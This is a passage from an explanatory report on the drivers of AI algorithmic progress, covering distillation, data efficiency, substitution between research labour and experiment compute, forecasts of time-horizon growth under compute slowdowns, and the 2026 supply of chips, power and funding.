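The results also depend on the choice of test. The Pile, a collection that includes scientific papers, computer code and legal opinions, did worse than the older OpenWebText. The benchmarks were mostly multiple-choice questions in ordinary English, so they barely measured much of what a model could learn from The Pile. A test of programming or law might have ranked the collections differently.

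The two explanations are compatible, since better data could steepen the curve. They also cover different periods. The move from LSTMs to transformers was over before 2019, so it cannot explain any of the gain that Patel and Han measured. Ho observes that, more recently, capabilities rose for a year without much growth in training compute. Better data explains this more easily than gains from scale do.

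### Compute hidden in a larger model

Distillation can make a model look far more efficient to develop than it was. DistilBERT, an early distilled language model, kept 97% of the performance of its teacher, BERT, with 40% fewer parameters and 3% of the training compute. That is a 33-fold saving in compute if only the student's training is counted. But the student's training required the teacher, and training both took 103% of the compute used for BERT alone.

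The developer saves compute overall if it uses the teacher repeatedly. Suppose the teacher is used only to train students, and each student takes 3% as much compute as the teacher. With ten students, the total compute per student is 13% of the teacher's, a gain of about 7.7-fold. With a hundred, it is 4%, a gain of 25-fold. A fair comparison has to divide the teacher's compute among all its uses, including direct use by customers, and developers rarely publish enough information to do this.

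Synthetic data raises the same problem, because published figures usually leave out the larger model that generated it. Some of the studies in the table tried to exclude distilled models and those trained on synthetic data but still found very fast progress, so distillation and synthetic data can't fully explain it. Ho is not convinced that the known gains from better data and from scale add up to the measured total.

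Distillation also helps followers more than leaders. A smaller developer can use it to match last year's best performance with a fraction of the compute, but a developer whose model is already the best has no stronger model to learn from. Estimates based on a fixed score measure this catching up, and may overstate how much further the leader can go with the same budget.

### Trends in data efficiency

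A method can save compute without saving data, so researchers need to measure data efficiency separately. In reinforcement learning, they can count how many attempts a system needs to reach a given score. Florian Dorner did this in *Measuring Progress in Deep Reinforcement Learning Sample Efficiency* (2021) and found that efficiency had improved roughly exponentially. The table gives the time for efficiency to double and the equivalent yearly gain.

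| Task | Doubling time | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Atari games | 10–18 months | 1.6–2.3 times |
| Simulated robot control, from exact positions | 5–24 months | 1.4–5.3 times |
| Simulated robot control, from images | 4–9 months | 2.5–8 times |

An algorithm can save data without saving compute. EfficientZero, for instance, learned Atari games from little gameplay but used extra compute to model each game and search ahead.

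The evidence for language models is much weaker. Ho and his co-authors fitted a scaling law to separate savings in parameters from savings in data, and attributed most of the progress to data efficiency. But the confidence intervals were very wide, and small changes to the fitting procedure sometimes reversed the result. Better training text could also produce the same pattern, because a model learns more from each token of it, even with the same learning method.

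Patel (2026), in *The sample efficiency black hole*, doubts that language models have become much more data-efficient. He thinks developers have mainly given them broader and better data. The experiments with ensembles and strong regularization described earlier showed data savings on a fixed sample, but at small scale and with far more compute than usual.

People learn language from far fewer words than models do. The BabyLM challenge, a competition to train models on as much text as a child might encounter, assumes that children hear 2 to 7 million words a year, or less than 100 million by age 13. DeepSeek-V3 was trained on about 11 trillion words, over 100,000 times as many. Larger models alone would not close this gap. In a talk transcribed in Web Directions' *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel uses scaling laws to argue that even unlimited parameters would improve data efficiency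 only slightly. Under the corrected Chinchilla law, an infinitely large model would still need about a seventh of the text that a compute-optimal model needs to reach the same loss.

The comparison is somewhat unfair because a child also learns from sight, touch and conversation, and DeepSeek-V3 learned far more facts than any 13-year-old knows. In a reply to Patel, O'Neill accepts the million-fold gap but argues that it measures "the wrong loop". Pretraining resembles the outer loop of meta-learning, so a fairer test would give people and trained models the same unfamiliar task and count the examples each needed.

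### Savings that themselves need compute or data

Some algorithmic progress replaces compute directly. If a new activation function is 1.17 times as efficient at every scale, a developer on a fixed budget benefits as soon as it adopts the function. Other gains grow with scale, so a developer that doesn't increase its compute gets less from them. According to figures from Gundlach and colleagues, a developer that stayed at 10¹⁵ operations gained 6.3-fold from the transformer and the other changes tested, and perhaps twofold from mixture-of-experts designs. Together, these gains average about 1.26-fold a year over eleven years, compared with 2.23-fold for developers at the frontier, who kept increasing their compute.

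When progress is measured in effective compute, gains from a larger compute budget can be mistaken for gains from better algorithms. A tenfold increase in a transformer's training compute is a 24-fold increase in effective compute when measured in LSTM operations, because the transformer's advantage over the LSTM also grows, but only a tenfold increase when measured in transformer operations. A forecast that combines the 24-fold figure with a separate trend for algorithmic progress would count the growth in that advantage twice.

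Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) argues that if many past algorithmic gains grew with compute, regulatory limits on algorithmic research would probably do little while budgets kept rising. It also treats this pattern as weak evidence against projecting past algorithmic progress into the future.

Gains from data have a different limit, which is the finite stock of text to select from. Most of the collections that Patel and Han tested were selected from the same archive of web pages, so the gains came from filtering out more of the useless text and keeping more of the useful text. Once a developer has the best selection, further progress of this kind requires new text, human experts or a model that can generate good data.

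Forecasting progress with compute held fixed requires knowing how fast new methods improve results at the current scale, using data developers can still obtain. The yearly estimates in the table don't isolate that rate, because they come from years when both compute and data quality were rising.

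## What research on algorithms itself needs: people and experiments

Researchers can rarely tell in advance whether a new training method will work, so they train models with and without it and compare the results, which takes compute. A developer whose compute stops growing can therefore neither train larger models nor run more experiments to find better methods. How much this would slow research depends on whether more or better researchers could learn as much from fewer experiments.

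### Why small tests are not always enough

Testing an idea on a small model takes little compute but can mislead. One researcher interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) gave the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. It works with GPT-3 and GPT-4 but may not improve GPT-2, so a team that tried it only on small models might have given up on it. Conversely, Whitfill and Wu note that an algorithm that is good for GPT-2 might be bad for GPT-4.

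Teams try ideas on small models first and repeat the promising tests on larger ones. Suppose the final test of an idea needs 1% as much compute as the developer's largest training run. If the largest run grows fivefold in a year, so does the compute for that test. If researchers can rely on tests that need a hundredth as much compute, they can test 100 times as many ideas with the same compute.

Final training runs account for a small part of what developers spend on compute for research and development. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared this spending at three companies with the estimated cost of training their released models. Final runs made up 9.6% of about $5 billion at OpenAI in 2024. They made up 12.3% of $216 million at Z.ai and 22.6% of $141 million at MiniMax, two much smaller Chinese developers. Cunningham and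 colleagues cite similar proportions for OLMo 3, a family of open language models.

The remainder paid for synthetic data and unreleased models as well as experiments. The figures measure spending rather than computation, and chips are idle more often during experiments than during a long final run. MiniMax's share is also uncertain because its video model could have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million to train.

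### What five researchers expected from 900 times the labour

In March 2024, Forethought's interviewers asked five current or former researchers at leading AI companies to imagine a company suddenly replacing each employee with 30 digital copies, each thinking 30 times as fast as the original. The company would then have 900 times as much cognitive labour. Its compute for experiments and training would keep growing at the recent rate, and it would get extra compute to run the copies.

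The table gives the researchers' estimates. The last column is the time progress would normally take divided by the time it would take in the scenario.

| Researcher | Speed-up of one past project | Progress in the scenario | Implied speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 times | 3 years' worth in 2 years, 10 in 4–5, 30 in 10 | 1.5–3 times |
| 2 | 2–10 times | 5 years' worth in 1.5 years | 3.3 times |
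| 3 | 8–11 times, possibly much more | 60 years' worth in 3 years | 20 times |
| 4 | 10 times | 3 years' worth in 0.3 years, 10 in 3–4 | 2.5–10 times |
| 5 | No figure | 3 years' worth in 1 year, 10 in 1–2 | 3–10 times |

Forethought summarises the range as 2 to 20 times. Most of the researchers said the main constraint was how long experiments take to run. One said that experiments at their company already had to wait for compute.

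The researchers' numerical estimates differed most on the gain from allocating staff and compute better. Researcher 5 expected this to speed up a project by 5%, while Researcher 3 guessed 10 to 100 times but was very unsure. They also disagreed on how far small experiments could replace large ones. Researcher 1 thought that running experiments at the smallest useful scale would speed them up by 5%, while Researcher 3 expected a tenfold gain. Faster programmers would help with small experiments, because writing the code takes much of the time. They would help less with large experiments, because teams have usually fixed most of the bugs in smaller runs.

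Researchers also disagreed about how much better experimental design would help. One thought that skilled people already choose experiments well, and that noisy results limit how much better anyone could do. Another suspected that a few experiments produce most of the value, in which case choosing better ones could help a great deal.

The five were guessing about a situation none of them had experienced. Forethought found them through its own contacts and regards their views as most typical of researchers who expect fast progress. But even the most optimistic estimate is far below 900.

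### Research speed with unlimited labour

Whitfill and Wu describe research with this production function:

Ȧ = θ·A^φ·F(K, L)^λ

A is the quality of a company's algorithms, and Ȧ is the rate at which it improves. F is research effort, which combines experiment compute K and cognitive labour L. L includes AI systems that do a researcher's work, but the compute that runs them does not count towards K. The exponent λ is at most 1 and accounts for effort wasted when many people work in parallel. The exponent φ describes how past progress affects later progress. If φ is below 1, each percentage gain in quality is harder to find than the last. The parameter θ sets the scale.

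For F, they use the CES formula introduced earlier, with s as the weight on compute:

F = (s·K^ρ + (1−s)·L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Set K and L to 1 at their present levels, so that F is also 1, then increase labour while experiment compute stays fixed. If ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks towards zero as L grows. Only the compute term is left, and research effort approaches

F = s^(1/ρ)

With s = 0.5 and ρ = −0.4, the limit is 0.5^(−2.5), or about 5.7. If research speed is proportional to effort (λ = 1), no number of researchers could make algorithms improve more than about 5.7 times as fast as they do now. The table shows research speed for several values of ρ, with s at 0.5.

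| ρ | σ | 900 times the labour | 100,000 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.50 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 4.8 | 5.5 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 10 | 20 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 17 | 66 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 1 | 30 | 316 | no limit |

The interview estimates of 2 to 20 times correspond roughly to values of σ between 0.5 and 0.93. This comparison is loose, because the formula treats a copy that thinks 30 times as fast as equal to 30 ordinary researchers. Even so, the five researchers' answers are compatible with both a very low ceiling and one too high to matter for a long time.

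### Compute's share in research output

The ceiling also depends on s, which measures how strongly research speed responds to experiment compute at present levels. If 1% more compute raises research speed by 0.3%, s is 0.3. In a company that minimises costs, s equals compute's share of research spending.

In *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022), Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson estimated this share from published work in computer vision. They collected 151 models from 2012 to 2021 that classified images or located objects in them. For each model, they measured the compute used and the improvement over the standard model of the time. To measure each research team's skill, they trained a neural network on the team members' earlier records to predict how often a paper would be cited and how prestigious its journal would be.

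With both tasks combined, doubling compute was associated with about 11–13% faster progress, and doubling the skill measure with about 21–23%. Compute's share of the combined effect was about 35%, and estimates for the separate tasks ranged from 29% to 44%. By comparison, equipment makes up 3–20% of spending in most American academic science and engineering.

They also tested whether σ differed from 1 and found estimates close to 1, slightly above it for the tasks with the most data. This supports fairly easy substitution, but they counted only the compute used for the published model and left out the failed experiments that preceded it. The skill measure also has no natural unit, so it is unclear what doubling it would mean in practice.

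Spending at AI companies suggests that compute's share is larger. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' pay makes up about a third of the cost of developing a model. If compute accounts for the other two thirds, the ceiling is 2.8 times present speed with ρ at −0.4, and 7.6 times with ρ at −0.2. With compute's share at 35%, the ceilings are about 14 and 190 times present speed. A useful estimate of maximum speed therefore requires a good estimate of s as well as σ.

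### Whitfill and Wu's two estimates of σ

Companies' responses to prices can reveal σ. Compute has become much cheaper relative to researchers' wages, and a company that can easily replace labour with compute should respond by using far more compute per researcher. For a company that minimises its costs, the CES formula implies

ln(K/H) = σ·ln(w/r) + constant

where H is the number of human researchers, w their wage and r the price of compute. If compute becomes ten times cheaper relative to wages, compute per researcher rises about threefold when σ is 0.5, tenfold when σ is 1 and 380-fold when σ is 2.58.

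Whitfill and Wu fitted this equation to yearly data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, comparing each company with itself over time. They assumed that humans, not AI, did all the research work before 2025. They took headcounts from the business database PitchBook, wages from company accounts, job advertisements and salary websites, and compute prices from the cost of renting chips. They estimated σ at 2.58, which makes compute and labour gross substitutes.

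Their other version replaces total compute with the number of experiments that are close in size to the company's largest models:

E = x·K/T

T is the compute used to train the company's models, and x allows for learning from smaller experiments. If results at a thousandth of full size are reliable, x is 1,000. With this definition, σ was −0.10. The model doesn't allow a negative σ, but the standard error was 0.18, or 0.42 after allowing for errors in the data, so the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers add nothing unless the number of frontier-sized experiments also grows.

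The same history can give opposite answers, depending on how the compute input is measured. Suppose a company's wages and headcount stay the same while compute becomes ten times cheaper, and its research compute and training compute both grow 100-fold. If the input is total research compute, it became ten times cheaper and the company used 100 times as much per researcher, so σ is 2. If the input is frontier-sized experiments, each one became ten times more expensive, because it takes 100 times as much compute at a tenth of the price. The company still ran the same number per researcher, so σ is 0.

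Whitfill and Wu repeated the analysis with different data and methods.

| Data or method | σ, total compute | σ, frontier-sized experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| From 2020 only | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Local wages used to correct for bias | 2.77 | 0.13 |

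They describe the results as similar throughout, but the evidence that the inputs are substitutes is less consistent. Calculating compute prices differently puts σ slightly below 1. The estimate for 2020 onwards has a standard error of about 0.65, so it can't rule out a σ of 1 or less.

The evidence for complements depends on a very rough assumption. Whitfill and Wu had only one figure for research compute, a news report that OpenAI spent a third as much on it as on training in 2024. They applied that ratio to every company and year, which assumes that the number of frontier-sized experiments stays constant, and they warn that this could make their estimate badly wrong. The equation explains 98% of the variation in compute per researcher, but training compute appears on both sides of it, so the close fit is not strong evidence.

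Denain and Wu's figures imply that OpenAI spent about nine times as much on other research and development as on final training runs that year, rather than a third as much. The two sources may define training differently. An error of the same size every year would not affect σ, but a ratio that changed over time would.

Whitfill and Wu do not choose between the two versions. The one based on total compute has better data, but adding training compute to the equation changed the estimate of σ, which should not have happened if that version were correct. Other weaknesses they list include the small number of companies, the use of the CES formula and the assumption that all researchers are equally skilled. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) also calls the evidence mixed, because nobody knows whether experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training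 runs.

### Manufacturing as a guide to AI research

Without good data on AI research, some economists and forecasters have borrowed estimates from other industries. Epoch AI cited Oberfield and Raval's 2014 estimate of σ between labour and capital in American manufacturing, which was 0.7, and argued that a similar value in AI research would stop software-only progress before efficiency had improved tenfold.

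In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson disputes the comparison. He reports that estimates of ρ from the wider economy run from −1.2 to −0.15, but thinks the likely range for AI research is −0.2 to 0. One reason is that substitution gets easier with time. A factory that suddenly gets more workers can't use them all well at first, but over the years it can adopt methods that suit its new mix of workers and machines, so long-run estimates of σ are higher and often close to 1. Davidson thinks very fast AI researchers could reorganise their work in days or weeks.

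The estimates also come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold, whereas automated research could change it by a factor of thousands. They cover the effect of adding workers, but not of making them smarter. Davidson cites a survey of eight AI researchers whose median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher were as good as the best employee instead of the typical one.

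He also finds the low ceilings implausible in themselves. Researchers with unlimited time could run smaller experiments, stop unpromising ones early and improve every part of the software, while a washing-machine factory has few comparable options. They could also choose whichever route to progress needs the least compute. He finds it hard to believe that the maximum is below ten times the present speed. If he is right, ρ cannot be below about −0.3 when s is 0.5.

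This last argument is weaker than the others because it relies on intuition about the quantity in dispute. In Forethought's interviews, Researchers 1 and 2 expected 900 times the labour to speed up research by only 1.5 to 3.3 times. With ρ at −0.4, that much labour would already make research 4.8 times as fast as it is now, so their estimates fit the low ceiling better than the range Davidson prefers.

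### Objections from the history of compute

Past growth in compute is hard to reconcile with a low σ. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that training compute has grown four to five times a year since 2010. Even fourfold annual growth multiplies compute about a millionfold in ten years. Suppose research compute grew that fast, research labour grew 100-fold over the same decade, and the two matter equally today. With ρ at −0.4, ten times as many researchers at the start of the decade would have sped up progress by only about 4%. Extra researchers would have been worth almost nothing compared with extra compute, which is hard to believe when companies were competing to hire them.

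Spending gives a similar result. If σ is 0.7, a company's compute spending per dollar of wages should fall to about a quarter of its previous level when compute becomes 100 times cheaper relative to labour. Instead, compute has become one of AI companies' largest costs. Whitfill and Wu's estimate of 2.58 comes from this same pattern, so the pattern does not independently confirm it.

Counting the frontier-sized experiments a company can run addresses both points. That number may have changed little, because the company's largest training runs grew along with its research compute. The company also has to buy much more compute each year to keep that number steady.

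Davidson replies that the number of near-frontier experiments possible worldwide has fallen over the past ten years, because the largest training runs grew faster than the total supply of compute. If progress depended on these experiments, it should have slowed. But the worldwide number matters less if companies keep their results secret, since each can then learn only from its own experiments. Labour also grew over this period, which could have hidden part of the effect.

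### Alternatives to a fixed trade-off

The CES formula describes how much research a company gets from its inputs at one moment, but it leaves out how better algorithms increase those inputs. If a method doubles efficiency, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability and twice as many AI researchers. The inputs to research are then A·K and A·L, where L is labour performed by AI.

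In the CES formula, doubling both inputs doubles research effort for any value of σ:

F(2K, 2L) = 2·F(K, L)

Even if compute and labour were perfect complements, better algorithms would therefore keep increasing the amount of research possible with a fixed stock of chips. The ceiling calculated above assumes that only labour grows. Progress could still slow if this effect doesn't fully offset the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

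The argument fails if researchers have to test their ideas on models near the frontier. A more efficient method lets a developer train a better frontier model with the same compute, and researchers then have to test their next idea on a model that good. Whitfill and Wu point out that the efficiency gain applies equally to research compute and training compute, so it cancels out of K/T. Developers could avoid this by testing ideas on models of a fixed ability, but only while those tests still predict what works in better models.

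Besiroglu and colleagues' model of research uses the Cobb–Douglas form, where σ is 1, so it has no ceiling:

Ȧ = B·A^θ·S^γ·C^β

Here S is the skill of the scientists, C is computing capital and B sets the scale.

A third possibility is to limit the gains from labour but not those from compute. For example, progress could be proportional to K^β·m(L), where m rises with labour but never exceeds some maximum M. More compute would then always help, but extra researchers would stop helping once every experiment was already designed as well as possible. This avoids the conclusion that researchers were almost worthless when compute was scarce, but it implies that they eventually become nearly worthless as their numbers grow, even if compute grows just as fast.

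Cunningham and colleagues do not assume a formula for how people, AI and experiments combine, because they think nobody knows the right one. To judge whether progress is accelerating now, they need only the percentage gain in research from a one per cent gain in AI capabilities, which a company could measure directly. But that number falls if experiments become the bottleneck, and σ determines how quickly. A measurement made today would therefore not be enough to predict how research will respond to a much larger increase in AI labour.

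### Measuring substitution inside a laboratory

To measure σ, Cunningham and colleagues propose that AI companies give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and experiment compute. The experiment would be expensive, but varying AI labour instead of human labour could reduce the cost. The cheapest option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute or both.

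A question about doubling would probably not be precise enough to distinguish between values of σ, because they give clearly different results only when the mix of inputs changes a lot.

Recent data on the companies provides little such variation. According to Cunningham and colleagues, staff at leading developers grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025, while the total stock of AI chips grew about 3.3-fold a year. Coding agents are now changing the mix. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. Its researchers' spending on coding agents is doubling roughly every month, according to an October 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. OpenAI's total compute budget is growing much more slowly. Epoch AI reports that the company has committed about $50 billion for 2026, roughly three times the 2025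 figure.

Cunningham and colleagues still think coding models account for a small share of research spending, and companies publish almost no data on that share. If it becomes large while experiment compute only triples each year, companies could find out whether AI labour replaces experiments by recording how many experiments each advance required, how large they were, and how much code the agents wrote.

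## The pace of progress when compute or data grows more slowly

A forecast of AI progress under slower growth in compute has to assume something about whether methods would keep improving at the old rate.

### Splitting the growth of effective compute

Growth accounting divides the growth of an output among its inputs. Effective compute is A·C, where A is the level of methods and C is training compute. Its growth rate is the sum of the growth rates of A and C, provided that each rate is the natural logarithm of the factor by which the quantity grows each year.

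Suppose compute grows fourfold a year and methods improve threefold. Effective compute then grows 12-fold a year. On a logarithmic scale, compute accounts for 56% of this growth (ln 4 / ln 12) and methods for 44% (ln 3 / ln 12).

If compute grew only twofold a year and methods still improved threefold, effective compute would grow sixfold. But slower growth in compute could also slow the improvement in methods, because researchers need compute to test their ideas and some methods save more compute on larger models. The accounting correctly divides past growth between compute and methods, but it doesn't show what caused methods to improve.

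### When better methods depend on more compute

A standard equation from the economics of research makes the dependence explicit:

dA/dt = θ·A^(1−b)·E^λ

This is Whitfill and Wu's research equation with φ = 1−b and experiment compute as the only research input. Here E stands for that compute, not the floor on loss as in the scaling laws. New ideas become harder to find more quickly when b is larger.

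Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of methods:

g_A = θ·E^λ/A^b

This rate stays constant only if E^λ and A^b grow equally fast, which requires λ·g_E = b·g_A. In steady growth, therefore,

g_A = (λ/b)·g_E

If methods improve faster than this, A^b outgrows E^λ and the rate falls. If they improve more slowly, the rate rises.

In the example, λ/b is 1.10/1.39, or 0.79, if experiment compute also grows fourfold a year. When compute growth slows to twofold a year, g_E falls to 0.69 and g_A eventually falls to 0.55, so methods improve by a factor of about 1.7 a year. Effective compute then grows about 3.5-fold a year, compared with sixfold if methods improved independently of compute.

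Methods take time to slow down. The table shows their yearly gain after a sudden change in compute growth, assuming that λ is 1.

| Compute after the change | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 5 | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles every year | 2.4 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| Stays constant | 2.0 | 1.4 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.0 |

With constant compute, methods would still improve about fivefold over five years, compared with 243-fold at the old rate. But they would double in the first year, so an observer could easily conclude too early that methods don't need more compute to keep improving.

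### A forecast of time horizons

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) applied this equation to time horizon, a measure from METR, an organisation that tests AI models. A model's time horizon is how long a person would need to do the software tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. The time horizon of leading models doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

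They assume that the time horizon depends only on effective compute and that better methods depend only on experiment compute. They also assume that training and experiments keep fixed shares of a developer's research and development compute. Since both the time horizon and this compute had grown at steady rates, it follows that

growth of time horizon = γ·(1 + λ/b)·growth of compute

where γ is the percentage increase in the time horizon from one per cent more training compute, with methods fixed. Halving the growth rate of compute then halves the growth rate of the time horizon, so each doubling takes 14 months instead of seven.

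The forecast depends on γ staying constant as compute grows. To check this, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes in the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, mostly using time horizons estimated from other benchmarks. A single value of γ, estimated at 0.454, fitted the 30 data points fairly well over about four orders of magnitude of compute. At that value, ten times the training compute lengthens the time horizon about 2.8 times. The gains showed some signs of tapering off in the largest models.

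Methods were nearly the same within each family, so this test gives no evidence on whether better methods require more experiment compute. That half of the model is still an assumption, and most of the dispute described in the previous section is about whether it is true.

The projection of future compute uses OpenAI's own spending forecasts to 2030, as reported by The Information, and assumes that computation per dollar will keep improving at its past rate. In this projection, compute grows at close to its old rate until about 2028 and then slows. The results are compared with a simple extension of the old trend.

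| Milestone | Delay |
|---|---|
| One-week tasks, 50% success | 2 years |
| One-month tasks, 50% success | 4 years |
| One-month tasks, 80% success | 7 years |
| One-week tasks, 50% success, if gains from compute taper off | 7 years |

A slowdown delays distant milestones more than near ones because more of the growth needed to reach them happens after it begins. A month of work is about four weeks, so moving from one-week to one-month tasks takes two more doublings. If each doubling takes 14 months instead of seven, those two add 14 months to the delay. For the same reason, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (METR, 2025) notes that long-range forecasts depend much more on the doubling time than on the exact starting point.

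The calendar dates behind the delays are less useful. The main forecast has AI doing one-month tasks in 2033 instead of 2029, but it extends a trend measured only up to 2025. Epoch AI has since found that progress on its capability index and some other measures sped up after the first reasoning models. If time horizons grow faster before 2028, more milestones will arrive before compute growth slows, and their delays will be shorter.

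### Adding research labour to the forecast

In an appendix, Whitfill and colleagues add human researchers to the equation. They use the Cobb–Douglas form, in which labour and compute substitute for each other fairly easily, and the growth rate of methods becomes

g_A = (λ/b)·(s·g_E + (1−s)·g_L)

where g_L is the growth rate of labour and s is the weight on compute. With s at about a third, λ/b at 0.95 and staff growing 1.6-fold a year, halving compute growth reduces time-horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%.

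Labour makes so little difference partly because staff numbers grow slowly. If labour grew fourfold a year, like compute, and kept doing so after compute slowed, the same formula would give a reduction of about a third. AI systems that do research could make effective labour grow that fast or faster. Whitfill and colleagues leave labour out of their main model, which rules out software-only acceleration, and they say the forecast applies only until such acceleration begins.

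METR takes a middle position in its paper. It expects limits on compute to slow the growth of time horizons "somewhat", with more investment in algorithms making up part of the difference.

### Compute, power and chips in late 2026

By late 2026, the world's supply of AI chips was growing more slowly than the compute of the leading developers. Epoch AI reported in October that the computing capacity added each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, compared with roughly sixfold in 2023. There was some evidence of a further slowdown, but it was not statistically significant and may only reflect a pause before Nvidia's sales figures included its next generation of chips, Rubin.

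If additions keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the total stock will eventually grow at the same rate. Its growth is already close to that, with computing capacity rising 2.6-fold in the year to November 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. The hardware's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold, because that also depends on memory and on communication between chips. Counting operations alone can therefore understate the growth in how much AI work the hardware can do.

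The supply of AI chips is uneven from quarter to quarter. Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of Google's TPU chips in the third quarter of 2026, which together had twice the computing power of the previous quarter's shipments. Epoch AI found that advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory, rather than the processors themselves, were the main limits on chip production in 2025. A shortage of one component can hold back growth even when factories could make more of the others.

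Leading developers have increased their compute faster than the world's total has grown by taking a larger share of it. Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold a year and reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, while OpenAI's is growing threefold a year. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the two companies together used 15–20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If their compute grew fourfold a year and the world's grew 2.5-fold, they would need all of the world's AI compute after three and a half to four years.

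Their growth would have to slow before then unless chip production sped up. Worldwide spending on AI chips and data centres is already approaching $1 trillion a year. Epoch AI calculates that once this headroom is used up, spending would have to more than double every year to sustain fourfold growth. If λ/b is 0.79, slowing compute growth from fourfold to 2.5-fold a year would eventually cut growth in effective compute from 12-fold to about 5.2-fold a year.

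Several other limits could arrive earlier:

- **Power.** OpenAI's data-centre capacity rose from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 at the end of 2025, and the company expects at least 10 in 2027. AI worldwide already draws tens of gigawatts, comparable to New York state, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.
- **Length of training runs.** Longer runs have provided about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. Epoch AI expects runs to reach about nine months by around 2027, after which lengthening them further no longer makes economic sense.
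- **Construction time.** Larger projects take longer to plan and build, so Epoch AI expects investors to expand in smaller steps and check the returns before committing more.
- **Money.** In June 2026, capital spending by five of the largest cloud companies was on track to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. But Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) concludes from Anthropic's expansion that finance is unlikely to be the first constraint.

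Growth in the computing capacity of individual sites had not yet slowed by mid-2026. Epoch AI found that the record for a single data centre had doubled every seven months since August 2024. But the gap between countries is large. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Huawei's site in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the capacity of the largest American one.

### GPT-5 and the record of 2025–2026

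Training compute for the best models has already stalled once. Each new generation of GPT had used around 100 times the training compute of the last, but Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, used less than GPT-4.5, released that February. Most of the leading models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute. New text was also becoming scarce relative to the compute available for training.

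Capabilities kept improving. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one scale, on which GPT-4.5 scores 137.6 and GPT-5 scores 150. Between March 2023 and February 2025, the highest score among models without extended reasoning rose by about 6 points a year. From September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, the highest score among all models rose by 14 points a year. It kept rising, by nearly 15 points a year, from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026 and which scored 162.5.

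Progress may still have depended on compute. OpenAI's spending on compute for research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025, and the smaller training run was only part of that total. Whitfill and colleagues' forecast uses the total, so a single smaller run doesn't contradict it. But compute growth alone does not explain the acceleration. OpenAI's total compute had grown about fourfold a year, no faster than frontier training compute in earlier years, while the index rose more than twice as fast as before.

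Epoch AI attributes OpenAI's choice mainly to better returns from post-training and to pressure to release a model quickly, so it was not a clean test of a text shortage either. Pretraining was also still working. A comparison based on Meta's Llama 3 models in tmychow's *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting* shows that GPT-4.5 performed about as well as expected from its tenfold increase in pretraining compute over GPT-4.

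### Reinforcement learning, better data and longer answers

Reinforcement learning offered an unusually cheap way to improve models because developers had typically used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. In Epoch AI's illustration, the roughly tenfold gain from reasoning methods means that a model that would have taken $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training needs only $20 million of pretraining and the same $2 million of post-training.

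Post-training can grow without adding much to total compute only while it is a small share of the total. Suppose pretraining takes 100 units of compute and post-training starts at 1 and grows tenfold every four months, which is one estimate of its recent pace. After eight months, post-training has grown 100-fold, but total compute has only roughly doubled, from 101 to 200. The next tenfold increase raises the total to 1,100. Epoch AI therefore expected post-training to keep growing this fast for little more than a year, and training compute to start rising again afterwards.

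Better data may explain as much of the gain. Reinforcement learning needs environments, which consist of tasks and graders, and OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data that includes them. Anson Ho thinks the recent gains more likely came from better data than from methods that work better at scale. Some of the compute may also be hidden because it went into larger models that wrote training data for smaller ones.

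Reasoning models also use more compute on each question. OpenAI's Pro models use even more than its standard models, so comparing the two gives a rough idea of the benefit. GPT-5 Pro scored only 0.3 points above GPT-5 on the index, but GPT-5.5 Pro scored 3.0 points above GPT-5.5. At 14 points a year, 3 points is about two and a half months of progress. The confidence intervals overlap, however. The standard models also reason at length, so the comparison measures only the benefit of the extra compute that the Pro models use.

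The three explanations are hard to separate because developers changed all of these together. A reinforcement-learning run uses new tasks and training compute, and it teaches the model to write longer answers. Developers also needed experiments to find a recipe that worked. The index records only the final scores, so it cannot be used to work out how much of the gain came from each cause.

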